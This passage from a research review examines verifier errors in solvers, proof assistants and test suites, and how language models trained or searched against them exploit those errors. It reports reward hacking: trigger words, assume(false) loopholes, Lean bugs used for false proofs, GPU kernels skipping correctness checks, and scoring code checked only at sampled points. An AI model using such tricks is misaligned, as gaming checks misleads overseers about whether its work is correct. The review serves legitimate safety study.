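STORM found 29 previously unknown bugs of this kind in three of the seven mature solvers that Mansur and colleagues tested. One, in a z3 component that handles text, had existed for a long time, even though other researchers had run fuzzers designed specifically for such components. The formulas also looked realistic. When Mansur and colleagues reported the bug with the three conditions, the developer of the procedure asked which application had produced the formula, because he thought it came from a tool he had written for his doctorate.

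Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, had a language model read the documentation of each data type and write a small program that generates pieces of formulas. Earlier researchers had asked models to write whole formulas, and about half of the results were invalid. Each program produced 20 sample pieces. If none of the solvers could read a particular piece, the model revised the program using the error messages, for up to ten rounds. The search then ran without the model, which kept its computing needs low. The fuzzer removed pieces from existing formulas, filled the gaps with generated ones, and checked whether the solvers disagreed about the result.

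Sun and colleagues reported 45 bugs in z3 and cvc5, of which the developers confirmed 43 and have fixed 40. Besides wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, the bugs included one where cvc5 rejected a valid solution because it could not work out the value of one part of the formula. That bug disappeared without the phrase "there is a whole number f such that", although nothing else in the formula mentioned f. It involved an operation on sequences that is an extension specific to cvc5, and Sun and colleagues single out such new, solver-specific features as a source of bugs. Like the special values in the floating-point study, these features have had little testing from ordinary inputs.

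Neither count can be turned into a false acceptance rate. The number of bugs found depends on how long the search runs and what material it starts from, and a single bug might affect one formula in a thousand or one in a trillion. The verifier also changes during these searches, because developers fix the bugs that the fuzzers report. If an optimizer came across the same bug during training, the bug would go unreported and nobody would know to fix it.

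### Proofs of False

Proof assistants are harder to attack because their kernels are small. An attacker usually tries to get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so one accepted proof of it is enough to prove anything.

In March 2026, Stérin reported that an AI-assisted search had produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. He cautioned that the hints from experts had not been equal for the two systems. The result therefore does not show that Lean's kernel was safer, and within four months other people had found bugs in it.

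Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any statement. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and the bug required such a program to run in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new ability. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for proofs from untrusted authors, which checks an exported copy of the proof against a trusted version of the statement.

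The bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did affect comparator. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and helps run its development, describes what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On July 25, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

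Kumar's proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel left out a check on certain definitions of data types. Nanoda made that check, but it failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. If two checkers have independent bugs, hardly any ordinary proof will trigger both. Adding a second checker gives much less protection against someone who knows both bugs and can write one proof that exploits them together.

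The AI may have run into this exploit while trying to settle the conjecture, but the finished proof was certainly deliberate. De Moura explains that it was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression Lean never checked. The Lean Language Reference also treats the combination as something Kumar set out to demonstrate. He reportedly used it to draw attention to his new company, which relies on a competing proof checker that he co-wrote and that comes with a proof of its correctness.

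It is less clear how the Lean bug was first found. The nanoda bug had been reported and fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggested that the timing reflects the arrival of models strong enough to find the Lean bug. Even if the model found it by accident, a person then decided to make it work against a second checker. The episode is good evidence that a motivated person with a current model can get a false theorem past two kernels, but poor evidence about what a model would do if its only reward were an accepted proof.

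The exploit also needed a program that passed a definition straight to the kernel, because the part of Lean that processes ordinary definitions catches the error. A training setup that prohibited such programs would have blocked this exploit.

More bugs followed quickly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on August 10, lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and for a sixth problem that might be one. Only two of the five, Kumar's and one other, put people at risk if they relied on comparator without a second checker. By October, de Moura was describing AI agents as very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026), and the developers had begun to ship additional kernels. Five bugs within a few weeks suggests that they had become easier to find, though the list doesn't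 show how much effort each one took, since it leaves out searches that found nothing.

Some weaknesses lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The fault was in a basic function for cutting up text, and it affected every stable version up to that one. Researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, came across it while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. They were looking for flaws in code, but nobody had asked the model to look specifically for ways to make Lean accept false theorems.

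### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether a false Lean proof could get past human experts as well as the checking software, comparator. The one betting that it will has about eight years of experience with formal methods and a background in computer security. The other writes and reviews programs that run inside Lean files. For the first to win, someone must publish an AI-generated Lean proof within a year. The proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it in public. It must then take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof exploits a bug or that its statement subtly differs from what it appears to mean.

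Despite their bet, both specialists expect more soundness bugs and expect some models to exploit them. The first argues that companies want automatically checkable tasks for reinforcement learning, that theorem proving is an excellent source of them, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He notes that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and that it is unclear whether deliberate searches found all of them or some surfaced because a model was cheating in training. He expects that as models improve, reviewers will become unable to spot their tricks.

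His opponent thinks that other checks will still expose a trick that gets past the kernel. Anyone who suspects a proof can load the exported copy into a fresh Lean session and inspect every definition without running the author's code. For example, writing the faulty definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code immediately produces an error. The commands needed to interfere with Lean's normal checks are also distinctive, so a text search will often find them. People who reviewed the Collatz proof did detect the cheating.

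This defense is convincing for a short proof that people already distrust. It is weaker for long proofs, as the second specialist concedes, because a model can produce a hundred million lines of code, and a small trick is much harder to find in that much text. The text search also depends on knowing what to search for. The conditions of the bet still favor him, because a proof of a famous conjecture attracts the suspicion that the defense requires. A false proof about an obscure piece of software might never get two expert readers, so it could stand for years without affecting the bet.

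The outcome will be weak evidence about drift, whoever wins. The first specialist could win because somebody asked a model for a convincing fake, without any training pressure. The second could win even if models regularly cheated in training, as long as experts caught the published cases within two days.

The second specialist also admits that he gave little thought to misleading statements, which require no bug. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote one. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His Lean version requires the sum minus the even number to be zero, but it uses a form of subtraction that returns zero whenever the true result would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 therefore pass for every even number from 6 upward. For 20, for example, 6 − 20 counts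 as zero.

Comparator ran six kernel checks on the proof, and all six correctly accepted it, because the statement as written is true. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 was the correct sum only for 6. Altering one condition was enough to reach this unmodeled case, without any search or knowledge of the kernel. Trying the statement on the number 20 exposes it, if someone thinks to check that line.

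## Experiments that train or search for a verifier's approval

Automatic program repair was an early case in which researchers rewarded only a verifier's approval. A repair tool takes a program with a known bug, tries many small changes and reports one that makes all the tests pass. In 2015, Qi and colleagues found that most of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Repair tools are not built to look for gaps in the tests, as a fuzzer is, but wrong patches that passed were evidently easier to find than correct ones.

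Language models now learn from verifiers in a similar way, and researchers can follow how the outputs change as training goes on.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). Training then makes an answer more or less likely depending on its advantage,

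(r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If the verifier accepts one answer out of four, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73, regardless of why the verifier accepted it, and each rejected answer gets −0.58. If the verifier accepts all four or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

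A verifier that errs at random accepts a share τ of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, whatever the answers look like. The average reward is then τ for a correct answer and f for a wrong one. With τ = 1 and f = 0.5, the difference between the two is half what it would be under a perfect verifier, so learning should slow down but continue in the same direction.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted, so random errors can do more than slow learning down.

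The survey's main conclusion is that whether a verifier's errors are systematic or random matters more than how often they occur. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, whereas random errors have no such feature to learn.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by adding them to a checker that otherwise made no mistakes. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four answers to each question. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of 500 new questions that a model gets right with a single answer.

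| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

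Random errors lowered Qwen's score by up to about 3 points and OLMo's by 6 to 14, and the training curves mostly show delayed progress. When the checker accepted near misses, progress stopped early. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave, so nearly all answers in a group earned the same reward and the models had little to learn from.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the models learned a style of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, whereas with "python" they wrote what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output.

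To find out what separates these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on each of several dozen three-word trigger phrases. They recorded how often the untrained model used each phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. About 12% of the initial answers contained "to the result", and these tended to be better. Rewarding that phrase raised accuracy to a plateau of 68%. About 13% contained "reason step by", and these tended to be worse, because the model was repeating its instructions, which include the phrase. Rewarding it produced a model that did little except repeat the instructions and was right 2% of the time. "Let me verify" appeared in 6% of answers, which also tended to be worse. It became less common during training and did almost no harm.

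A trigger that worked only sometimes did much less damage. When "python" led to acceptance 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly delayed, probably because a wrong answer containing the word then earned half a point on average and doing the arithmetic soon earned more.

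Whether a program times out can depend on how busy the machine is. If the verifier approves timeouts, optimization would favor a program that always times out over one that does so on only half its runs. But on tasks the model almost never solves honestly, a program that times out half the time might still be its best way to get approval.

A model also has to produce the trigger before training can reinforce it. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python", so the checker's error had no effect even though it was present throughout.

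The initial error rate predicted the result poorly. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right value, it made fewer mistakes at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is a clear case of both drift and failure of transfer. However, a model could trigger these errors on every question with one word or one rough estimate, and the experiment doesn't show how common such errors are in verifiers that people use.

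Even simple optimizers can concentrate on errors like these. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, commands to software tools, and short programs. The checkers accepted 83%, 87% and 56%, respectively, of wrong outputs built to exploit typical bugs. Ray then ran a search that kept the answer templates with the highest rewards and altered them. When the faulty arithmetic checker supplied the rewards, the final answers earned an average of 0.967, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of them. When the search used the stricter checker instead, 76% of the final answers passed.

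Ray's search used only rewards, without access to the checkers' code. In a separate test that drew templates at random from a fixed pool, at least one of the first two fooled the arithmetic checker in 94 of 100 trials. Such templates were common in the pool, so the result is better evidence of how fast an optimizer uses a weakness within reach than of whether a language model would come across one.

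### Test suites with natural gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring gaps in tests. The MBPP programming tasks have about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 more per task. Zhang trained one copy of a model with the original tests as the reward and another with only the added tests, using the same 250 tasks and 400 training steps for both, and repeated this with five random seeds. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and how large an effect had to be to count.

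The original tests gave Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks, scored with the added tests, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points worse, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. The weak original tests inflated the reward but had no detectable effect on performance on new tasks.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the added tests also stayed flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share did not grow for two other small models either, each trained for 800 steps with three seeds. The evidence for one of them is weak, because the experiment would have missed a rise of about four percentage points more than half the time.

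The untrained models already wrote these wrong programs. On 9 of the 11 tasks Zhang examined that kept producing wrong approvals, the untrained models' approved but wrong programs gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. A check that takes little compute also predicted, before training, which tasks would later produce the most wrong approvals, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones.

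Transfer succeeds here, but the statistic was measured on the generator's own drafts, as the counting bound for best-of-N also requires. It also predicts the ranking of tasks better than it predicts the exact rates.

The flat share is evidence against drift, although the added tests were an imperfect check. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the added tests and confirmed a real mistake in about 48%. Many of the rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty added tests or invalid inputs.

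The optimization was also weak. Training raised accuracy on new MBPP tasks by only two to three points, and the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model with more training might find more.

One possible explanation for the contrast with "python" is that a gap in a test suite usually helps on only one task. Rounding numbers down may pass the tests for one function, but it doesn't help with the next task. The word "python" worked on every question, so each success reinforced a response that also worked on the others.

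Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that fits this explanation. Models had to find a general rule behind a set of labeled examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer produced the right labels. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker was an ordinary deterministic program, and the same shortcut worked across many tasks.

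### A better record on fixed answers, a worse result in training

Checkers for mathematics usually use handwritten rules to compare the final answer with a reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found that more than 99% of the answers such checkers accept are correct, but that the checkers reject about 14% of correct answers, for instance because "3 hours" and "180 minutes" look different. A language model can recognize many of these equivalents, so Huang and colleagues built a combined verifier in which a model judges only the answers that the rules reject.

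The first judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without further training. The second was a version of that model trained specifically for judging, and it did better on a fixed collection of answers that the rules had rejected. It accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

In reinforcement learning, the order reversed. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 39.8% before training. Accuracy reached 55.1% with the rules alone and 58.3% with the rules plus the untrained judge. With the specially trained judge, it peaked at about the same level, 58.1%. But after about 450 rounds, the rewards jumped while the ratings by GPT-4o, which served as the second source of truth, did not. The model had begun submitting a single character, such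 as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted them. Accuracy then fell and training collapsed.

Huang and colleagues later tested both judges with tricks of this kind. Isolated symbols fooled the untrained judge 24% of the time and the trained one 30%. Gibberish fooled the untrained judge 21% of the time and the trained one 11%. The untrained judge therefore had similar weaknesses, and a worse one for gibberish, but the model trained against it did not exploit them. Huang and colleagues report one run per verifier, so chance may have affected which weakness the model found. Regardless, the trained judge's better record on fixed answers did not protect it. Researchers have fooled many other model judges, sometimes with an answer consisting only of a colon.

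Gupta and Joshi also report that a verifier's true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, falls from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator gets stronger, which seems to show the verifier getting worse as the model improves. The figure comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models judged each other's answers without a reference answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

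Strong models' mistakes were harder to spot because an early error tended to lead to consistent reasoning and a tidy but wrong solution, while weak models often contradicted themselves. This is strong evidence that an error rate measured on one generator may not apply to another, like the 20-fold variation among test-suite error rates. It is not evidence of drift during training, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B are separate, finished models and nobody trained either against this judge.

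Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that such audits understate how often a model in training produces wrong answers it can exploit. Their claim that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning is slightly too strong, since Zhang counted wrong approvals throughout training, and Huang and colleagues compared the rewards with GPT-4o's ratings at every saved checkpoint. But the survey does not describe any study that measured a verifier's error rate on ordinary material, used it to predict the rate during training, and checked the prediction.

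The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### A formal verifier that accepts too little

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) shows that a program with a machine-checked proof can still be faked, though this should be much harder than faking an answer to a model judge. The system translates verified programs from Dafny to Verus. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the translations, each with a specification, code and a proof. Translations that Verus approved became examples in the model's prompt for the next round. The model's weights never changed, so it learned only from these examples.

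Verus checks the code against the specification, but the model also wrote the specification. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore added three filters. One searches the text for known loopholes. Another asks a model whether the translation matches the original program. The last has a model write a trivial program, such as one that always returns an empty array, and discards the specification if Verus approves it. A sorting specification that doesn't set the length of the result would fail this test.

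To see what the filters contributed, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them and ran the loop on 100 programs. At first, only one translation contained "assume(false)", a statement developers use temporarily while debugging a proof. It makes Verus assume something false, so any proof after that point succeeds. The translation was therefore approved and became an example, and before long the model was using the statement everywhere. The number of genuine translations stopped growing.

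After the statement was banned, the model switched to trivial specifications and an obscure debugging option that permits infinite loops. A loop that never ends never returns a wrong result, so a verifier that doesn't check for termination accepts it.

This is drift toward unmodeled cases, with a fixed formal verifier and a rule that rewards only completed proofs. It also fits the pattern from the arithmetic experiments, because "assume(false)" works on every program. The mechanism was unusually direct, since the model could copy the trick from its own prompt. Llama-3.1-70B is also an old model. With the filters in place, the system translated about 45% of 562 Dafny programs. It also collected 579 examples of what the filters are meant to catch, trivial programs that satisfied a faulty specification.

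### Long proofs and slow proofs

In mathematics, someone else usually supplies the statement, so the prover can't weaken it. A trained prover can still produce proofs that are unnecessarily hard to check. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProofOptimizer* that provers trained by reinforcement learning are rewarded only for correct proofs, and that their proofs are often bloated with redundant steps or use powerful automation where a simple step would do. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the ordinary written proof.

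Gu and colleagues trained a model to shorten such proofs and used Lean to check that each shorter version was still valid. The model samples many shorter versions, keeps the shortest valid one and repeats the process on it. The table shows the average reduction in length per proof.

| Source of the proofs | Average reduction in length |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 on miniF2F (competition problems) | 87% |
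| Goedel-Prover-V2 on PutnamBench (university competition problems) | 57% |
| Seed-Prover on four 2025 Olympiad problems | 49% |

Checking also became faster in many cases, and 28% of the proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast after shortening.

So provers rewarded only for correctness write proofs that are much longer than necessary and take somewhat longer than necessary to check. This doesn't show that training made the proofs longer, which would require comparing the same model's proofs before and after reinforcement learning, on theorems it could prove both times. Lean also accepted all of these proofs, so none was hard in the sense of causing a timeout.

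Length is only a rough guide to checking time. *Lean Refactor* (2026) compares two proofs of a competition problem about four whole numbers, where one condition is ab + a + b = 524. The long proof, of more than 130 lines, rewrites this as (a + 1)(b + 1) = 525 and works out the numbers step by step. The short proof, of only a few lines, bounds b by 525 and has Lean try each of the hundreds of possible values with its most compute-intensive tools. An optimizer that looked for short proofs could therefore make checking slower.

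### Timeouts that count as failures

If a timeout earns a reward of 0, training should push the model away from programs and proofs that time out. Suppose a model writes four correct programs for a task, and the verifier approves three and times out on the fourth. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The advantage formula gives the fourth program −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. Training makes programs like the fourth less likely, although its only fault is that it is hard to check.

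A timeout on a correct program is a systematic false rejection under this rule. Egashira and colleagues tested that kind of error with a checker that rejected every answer in English, even if the arithmetic was right. At first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, the false rejections quickly became rarer, and its arithmetic improved after a delay. OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. In both cases the outputs moved away from what the checker rejected. Developers of verified software similarly rewrite a proof until the solver finishes.

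Giving timeouts a reward of 0 has limited effects. With a 60-second timeout, a proof that takes 59 seconds gets the same reward as one that takes 1 second, so training gives the model little incentive to make proofs faster than necessary. This may be part of why trained provers' proofs contain so much unnecessary material. If every answer to a question times out, all the rewards and advantages are 0, so the model learns nothing from that question. Timeouts could therefore persist on the hardest tasks while they disappear elsewhere. The rule also does nothing about cases the verifier doesn't model, as AlphaVerus showed.

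Under "approve on timeout", a timeout earns a reward of 1, so training would favor timeouts instead of discouraging them. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that the effect depends on how often the untrained model already produces the trigger and whether the trigger goes with worse work. The model would easily find timeouts, since ESBMC timed out on over a third of the model-written programs, while only 13% of answers contained the trigger "reason step by". A program that is slow to check can still do its job, so the likelier outcome is a plateau, where nearly everything times out, everything passes and learning stops. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments rewarded timeouts.

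Partial credit falls between the two rules. In their comparison of generators, Zhou and colleagues counted half an acceptance when a judge ran out of space before reaching a verdict. They used this only to score finished answers. If it were used as a training reward, a wrong answer would earn half a point when the judge ran out of space and nothing when the judge rejected it.

Gupta and Joshi's survey does not report how often a verifier timed out or returned "unknown" as training went on. They recommend that researchers record the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with the share of invalid responses. Timeouts would be easy to add because the verifier logs them.

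## Reported cases from AI-written proofs, programs and constructions

In most of those experiments, researchers set out to study verifier errors. But verifiers have also wrongly approved outputs from systems built to prove theorems, speed up programs or find mathematical objects, even though no one asked those systems to break a verifier.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the proofs that never reached the kernel

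*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that the company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. Each round of reinforcement learning covered 256 problems, with 32 attempts at each. The larger model (671 billion parameters) solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. The smaller one (7 billion) solved 13 that the larger one had not, when it wrote proofs without reasoning first. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill that the smaller model had discovered in training, because its proofs often used certain library facts about the sizes of sets that never appeared in the larger model's proofs.

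Oddly, the small model also solved more PutnamBench problems than the large one, 23 to 16, when neither reasoned first and each had 1,024 attempts per problem. On ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, the large model was ahead as usual, by 31.2% to 24.7%. Reasoning first cut the small model's PutnamBench total from 23 to 11, although it helped on ProofNet.

DeepSeek published the models on April 30, 2025. The next day, in the forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), Wang Jingting pointed out that the two Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix proved nothing of substance. Both relied on "apply?", a command that searches Lean's library for facts that might help with the current goal. If none of them proves the goal, "apply?" prints suggestions and fills the gap with "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete.

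Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, explained why Lean 4.9.0 showed no errors or warnings for the false proofs. When Lean reports an error, it can insert a "synthetic" sorry and hide later error messages that involve it, since these are usually consequences of the first error. The apply? command inserted a synthetic sorry without reporting any error. The false proofs also contained a real error, a step that mentioned types at a level the theorem's statement did not allow for. Lean hid the message about this error and stopped before it could warn about the sorry or send the theorem to the kernel. Zhu reduced the trick to a two-step "proof" of False.

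Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called this a user-interface bug and not a soundness bug, because Lean never stored the theorem and no later proof could use it. That is correct for the kernel, but DeepSeek relied on the whole checking program as its verifier. That program treated a run without errors as a proof, so for DeepSeek's purpose this was a soundness bug. The case also resembles a pipeline accepting an "unknown" result, since apply? had failed to prove the goal.

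Several standard checks missed the problem. Lean's build command finished normally. So did lean4checker, which runs a file's stored theorems through the kernel again, because the false theorem had not been stored. Auguste Poiroux tested all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs under Lean 4.9.0 and found nothing wrong until Pietro Monticone pointed to an unfinished proof among them. Using Lean's command to list the theorem's axioms exposes the trick, because Lean reports that no such theorem exists. An automatic grader for students' Lean homework also catches it.

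Lean 4.13.0 had already removed the original bug, apparently before anyone reported it, but DeepSeek was still using 4.9.0. Zhu found a variant that worked in the newest version at the time, and the developers fixed that variant in 4.20.0.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three false proofs, one on miniF2F and two in the appendix of DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek reported solving 439 of the 488 miniF2F problems, so one false proof barely changes that score. The 13 extra Putnam solutions are more doubtful, because both examples printed in the appendix were false and the paper described their shared technique as common.

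Wrong approvals should matter most on hard problems, as they did in Stroebl and colleagues' data, because models find few correct proofs there. They can also be very rare per attempt and still produce false solutions. The larger model left 609 Putnam problems unsolved, and 1,024 attempts at each comes to about 624,000. Even if all 13 extra solutions were false, the bug could have occurred as rarely as once in 48,000 attempts.

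It is unclear how much training contributed. Zhu suspects that the model came across the bug because it made so many attempts, and the paper gives no figures on how often the model used `apply?` this way before reinforcement learning. The false miniF2F proof also seems accidental. GasStationManager (2025) writes in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that its `apply?` line was a failed attempt to prove a true intermediate statement.

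### AlphaEvolve and constraints checked only at some points

AlphaEvolve is a program-search system from Google DeepMind in which a language model alters programs, and code supplied by the user scores them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 problems, most of which involve finding a mathematical object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. Each program usually had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a good object, and received the score of the best one it found.

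Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited the scoring code instead of finding genuine solutions. One loophole arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the code tested it only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the code tests it at every multiple of 0.1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is 0 at all of these points, although it is −1 halfway between them. If negative values improve the score, the search will favor functions like this. The points in between are an unmodeled case, because the verifier's version of the problem leaves them out. Another loophole came from scoring with cheap language models, whose answers were unreliable.

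Testing on a finite range of cases can cause a milder version of the same problem. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to reproduce a published construction of Nikodym sets, which are sets of points over finite number systems, and scored its attempts on many primes. AlphaEvolve reproduced the construction, then slightly improved on it with tricks that happen to work for small primes.

The researchers noticed the loopholes themselves and recommend designing the scoring code more carefully. They also added independent checks for some results. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, they had a second AI system derive a formula for each set's size and compared it with the computed sizes for several primes. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a Lean proof. The four-dimensional proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked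 them by hand.

### The AI CUDA Engineer and kernels that do no work

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to translate ordinary machine-learning code into GPU kernels and an evolutionary search to make them faster. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Its evaluation program was supposed to check that each kernel's output was correct and measure its running time.

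Outsiders could not confirm the speedups, and Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found an exploit. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found a way to use memory to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana said that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and that the company had removed many of the loopholes from the evaluation program.

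Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel that does nothing can pass a benchmark for GPU kernels. The evaluation program reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the reference program's correct answer, so the comparison succeeds. Other submissions contain real kernel code that never runs, or call an existing library instead.

This bug is especially damaging in a search for speed. A kernel that does no work is faster than any kernel that does, so even one will rank first. Dorner and colleagues' negative results involve the same situation, where a rare kind of wrong output gets the highest scores and light selection gives little warning of it.

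The problem extends beyond one company's system. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that frontier models also exploited the evaluation setup in GSO, a set of realistic code-optimization tasks, although the tasks could be solved honestly.

### Isabelle's build command and lean-zip

Two other gaps did not come from optimization. Isabelle, another proof assistant, has its own "sorry" command, and its build command is supposed to reject files that use it, but the December 2025 release did not. Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, explains that a default setting for displaying results caused the system to treat the build as an interactive session, where unfinished proofs are allowed. This was a defect in Isabelle, since it affected people who followed the normal procedure. The developers replaced the release in January 2026. A model trained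 against the faulty version could have earned full reward for unfinished proofs if nothing else checked them.

The lean-zip test was a deliberate search for bugs, but in a library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. One theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. In the test, reported on kirancodes.me, a Claude agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours after the theorems and documentation had been removed so that it would not give up on code it believed to be flawless.

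A 156-byte archive with a false size field can trigger either of the two bugs found. The archive parser passes the claimed size to Lean's runtime without checking it against the size of the file. If the claimed size is several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and crashes. If it is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping, and the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and reads data past the end of them.

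Both bugs are unmodeled cases, since they lie outside what the proofs covered. Human-written software shows the same pattern. In 2011, Yang and colleagues found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a C compiler, but none in its verified optimization passes. The lean-zip bugs are therefore not evidence that the agents drifted toward whatever the proofs left out.

### Whether better engineering can close the gaps

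*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that proof assistants are unsafe as a reward for AI systems, for three reasons. First, a model can add an assumption that makes the proof easier but useless. For example, the axiom of choice makes it possible to prove that something exists without giving a way to compute it, which doesn't help someone who needs the algorithm. Second, proof assistants have deliberate back doors. ACL2 lets users mark code as trusted, and a user can exploit this to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. The authors don't assume their coworkers are competent or trustworthy. They treat them as AIs that tend to exploit their reward, which is their reply to the possible objection that people read such code carefully when a coworker sends it. Third, soundness bugs keep appearing. The proof assistant Agda's public issue tracker listed 9 open and 74 closed reports of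 proofs of False.

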